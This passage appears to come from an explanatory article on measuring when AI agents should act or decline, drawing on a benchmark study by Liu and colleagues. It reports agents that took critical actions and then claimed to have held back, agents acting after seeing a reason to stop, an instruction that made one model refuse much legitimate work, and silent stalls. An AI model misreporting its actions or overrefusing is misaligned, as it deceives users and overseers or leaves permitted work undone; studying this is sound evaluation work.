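Most worryingly, in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have declined, it took a critical action and then told the user that it had held back. Someone who read only the replies would have credited these agents with good judgement. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which would leave a real traveller with no flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acted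 and then claimed to have held back in about one in ten runs where the request involved changing the state.

In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only when the agent used a tool. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the reason and carried on. In 23%, it never came across the reason, and in the remaining 3%, it acted before the reason could have appeared. This suggests that giving agents more information would solve only part of the problem.

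### Better judgement or just more caution?

An agent can decline more often because it has become better at recognizing bad requests, or because it has become warier of all requests. Paired accuracy combines the two. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates them with two rates:

- H, the *hit rate*, is the share of tasks that the agent declines among those it should decline.
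- F, the *false-alarm rate*, is the share that it declines among those it should do.

Two numbers then describe the agent:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The *criterion* c is positive if the agent leans towards acting when in doubt, and negative if it leans towards declining.

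The table shows four hypothetical agents. The last column assumes that the agents succeed whenever they act and that the two tasks in a pair are independent.

| Agent | H | F | d′ | c | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 71% |
| Eager | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 49% |
| Wary | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 49% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The first three agents have equally good judgement, but the eager and wary ones score 22 points lower because one acts too readily and the other not readily enough. A developer could improve both by correcting this bias. The guessing agent has no such bias, so it needs better judgement to improve.

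Liu and colleagues calculated both numbers for their 17 models. Judgement (d′) ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar judgement (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leaned towards acting (c of 0.47) while Opus was almost neutral (0.01). Every model had a positive c, although the values for Opus and GPT-5 were too close to zero to be sure of the direction. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d′ hardly changed but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model acted more readily but was no better at distinguishing when it should, which Liu and colleagues say is to be expected from training that rewards action.

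These figures come from the agents' replies alone, so an agent that cancelled the flight and then claimed to have declined counts as a hit. Such runs were rare overall, but they probably inflate the figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 a little.

### Telling agents to hold back

Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions is an easy way to make it more careful. Liu and colleagues tried two versions on three models. The mild version allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if something was unclear or it couldn't complete the request correctly. The strong version required it to check that the request was clear, consistent and possible, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

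| Model | Added instruction | Did what it should | Declined what it should | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 1.35 | 0.38 |
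| | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

The strong instruction raised the paired accuracy of the two eager models by more than 20 percentage points. Opus was already balanced, and the instruction made it worse. Its d′ barely changed, so it had become more likely to decline good and bad requests alike. An evaluator who measured only how often agents declined bad requests would have ranked Opus with the strong instruction first, although it left almost half of the legitimate work undone.

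The strong instruction also seems to have improved the eager models' judgement. But Liu and colleagues wrote it knowing what kinds of trap were in their test, so some of that gain is probably coaching. The mild instruction is closer to what a company might write, and it changed almost nothing in DeepSeek's behaviour except the lean.

### The price of a spoiled record

Paired tasks work when an evaluator can build both versions. An agent cleaning a real table faces many small decisions at once, and the evaluator needs a score for the whole job. A simple one gives the agent 1 point for each error it fixes and subtracts k points for each correct record it spoils:

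score = fixed − k · spoiled

Applied to the five agents from the customer-records example, it gives the following scores, with the leader in bold.

| Agent | Fixed | Spoiled | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 29 | **20** | −20 | −70 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 17.8 | 16 | **8** | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| E | 50 | 100 | **40** | −50 | −450 | −950 |

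E scores the highest when k is below about 0.22, where 50 − 100k equals 30 − 10k. B then leads until k reaches 1.5, and C leads until it reaches 8.5. Above that, D leads with its one safe repair. A, which does nothing, never leads because D always scores one point more.

The untouched records don't enter the score, so these results would be the same in a database of 100,000 records. The score also counts omissions, because subtracting a point for every error left in place, instead of adding one for every error fixed, would lower all five scores by 50 and leave the ranking unchanged.

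A would come first if it competed only with B, C and E and k were above 9. That is the right result, because each of the others would then have done more harm than good. Doing nothing wins under this score only when no other agent does more good than harm, whereas no agent can ever beat it under a count of mistakes.

The score also tells an agent when to make a change. If it is right about a record with probability p, and a mistake would spoil a correct record, the edit is worthwhile on average when p > k · (1 − p), or

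p > k / (1 + k)

With k at 1, the agent should edit whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It needs to be 83% sure with k at 5, and 91% sure with k at 10. B was right in 75% of its changes, so its work was worth having only if k was below 3.

### Where k comes from

Four of the five agents lead at some value of k, so an evaluator who picks k after seeing the results can choose the winner. Checking the final state doesn't avoid this choice, because final-state accuracy depends on the number fixed minus the number spoiled, which ranks agents as if k were 1.

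The right value of k depends on what the records are for. Suppose the table is a mailing list for a newsletter. If an address is wrong, one person misses the newsletter, whether the address was wrong all along or the agent spoiled it. A k of 1 is then about right, and B did the best job. Now suppose the table holds bank details for refunds. When an old error comes up, the bank may reject the payment, and a clerk then spends ten minutes finding the right number. If a record the agent spoiled sends money to a stranger and the mistake takes three hours to sort out, k is 180/10 = 18. With k at 18, the firm should prefer D to C, and should prefer leaving the table alone to using B.

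If one table contains both kinds of data, the evaluator can use a different k for each column. If the costs are uncertain, it is more honest to give the range of k over which each agent leads than to pick one value. A firm that knows only that a spoiled record costs two to eight times as much as an unfixed one can still tell that C is the best choice.

Agents can't be relied on to be more cautious on their own when the stakes are higher. On the AgentAbstain tasks that they should have declined, the models' replies amounted to refusals in 63.0% of runs when the request involved changing the state and 62.0% when it was only for information. If mistakes that change records do more harm, whoever deploys the agent has to tell it so.

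### Why declining needs a stated reason

In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs where the agent should have declined, it made none of the critical writes but never said it was declining or that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count these silent stalls as failures because the user has nothing to act on. A user who hears nothing may assume the agent finished the job.

Silence is also poor evidence of judgement, since an agent that got lost or ran out of ideas leaves the same state behind as one that stopped on purpose. Kimi K2.5 stalled silently in 37.6% of these runs. When Liu and colleagues rescored the test with full credit for silence, Kimi's success at declining rose from 52.1% to 90.6%, the highest of all 17 models. Yet it completed only 64.2% of the tasks it should have done. Its paired accuracy rose from 33.5% to 57.6%. Half credit for silence left the overall ranking of the models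 almost unchanged.

Requiring a reason would also have made the idle agent fail on τ-bench. The agent would have had to tell the customer that the ticket was non-refundable, so an empty reply would not pass even though the database was correct. The reason should identify the actual obstacle, because otherwise an agent could pass with a stock apology.

The evaluator can add the value of a good reason to the score for the customer records. Suppose C also gives a clerk a list of 40 doubtful records with a reason for each, and the clerk checks them all and corrects the 20 that are wrong. If each correction is worth 1 point and each check takes 0.1 points' worth of the clerk's time, the list adds 20 − 40 × 0.1 = 16 points, which puts C ahead of B at every value of k. Without reasons, the clerk would have to investigate each record from scratch. If each check then took 0.5 points' worth of time,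 the list would add 20 − 40 × 0.5 = 0 points. An agent that listed all 1,000 records would lose 50 points even at 0.1 points per check, because the clerk would spend 100 points' worth of time to correct 50 errors.
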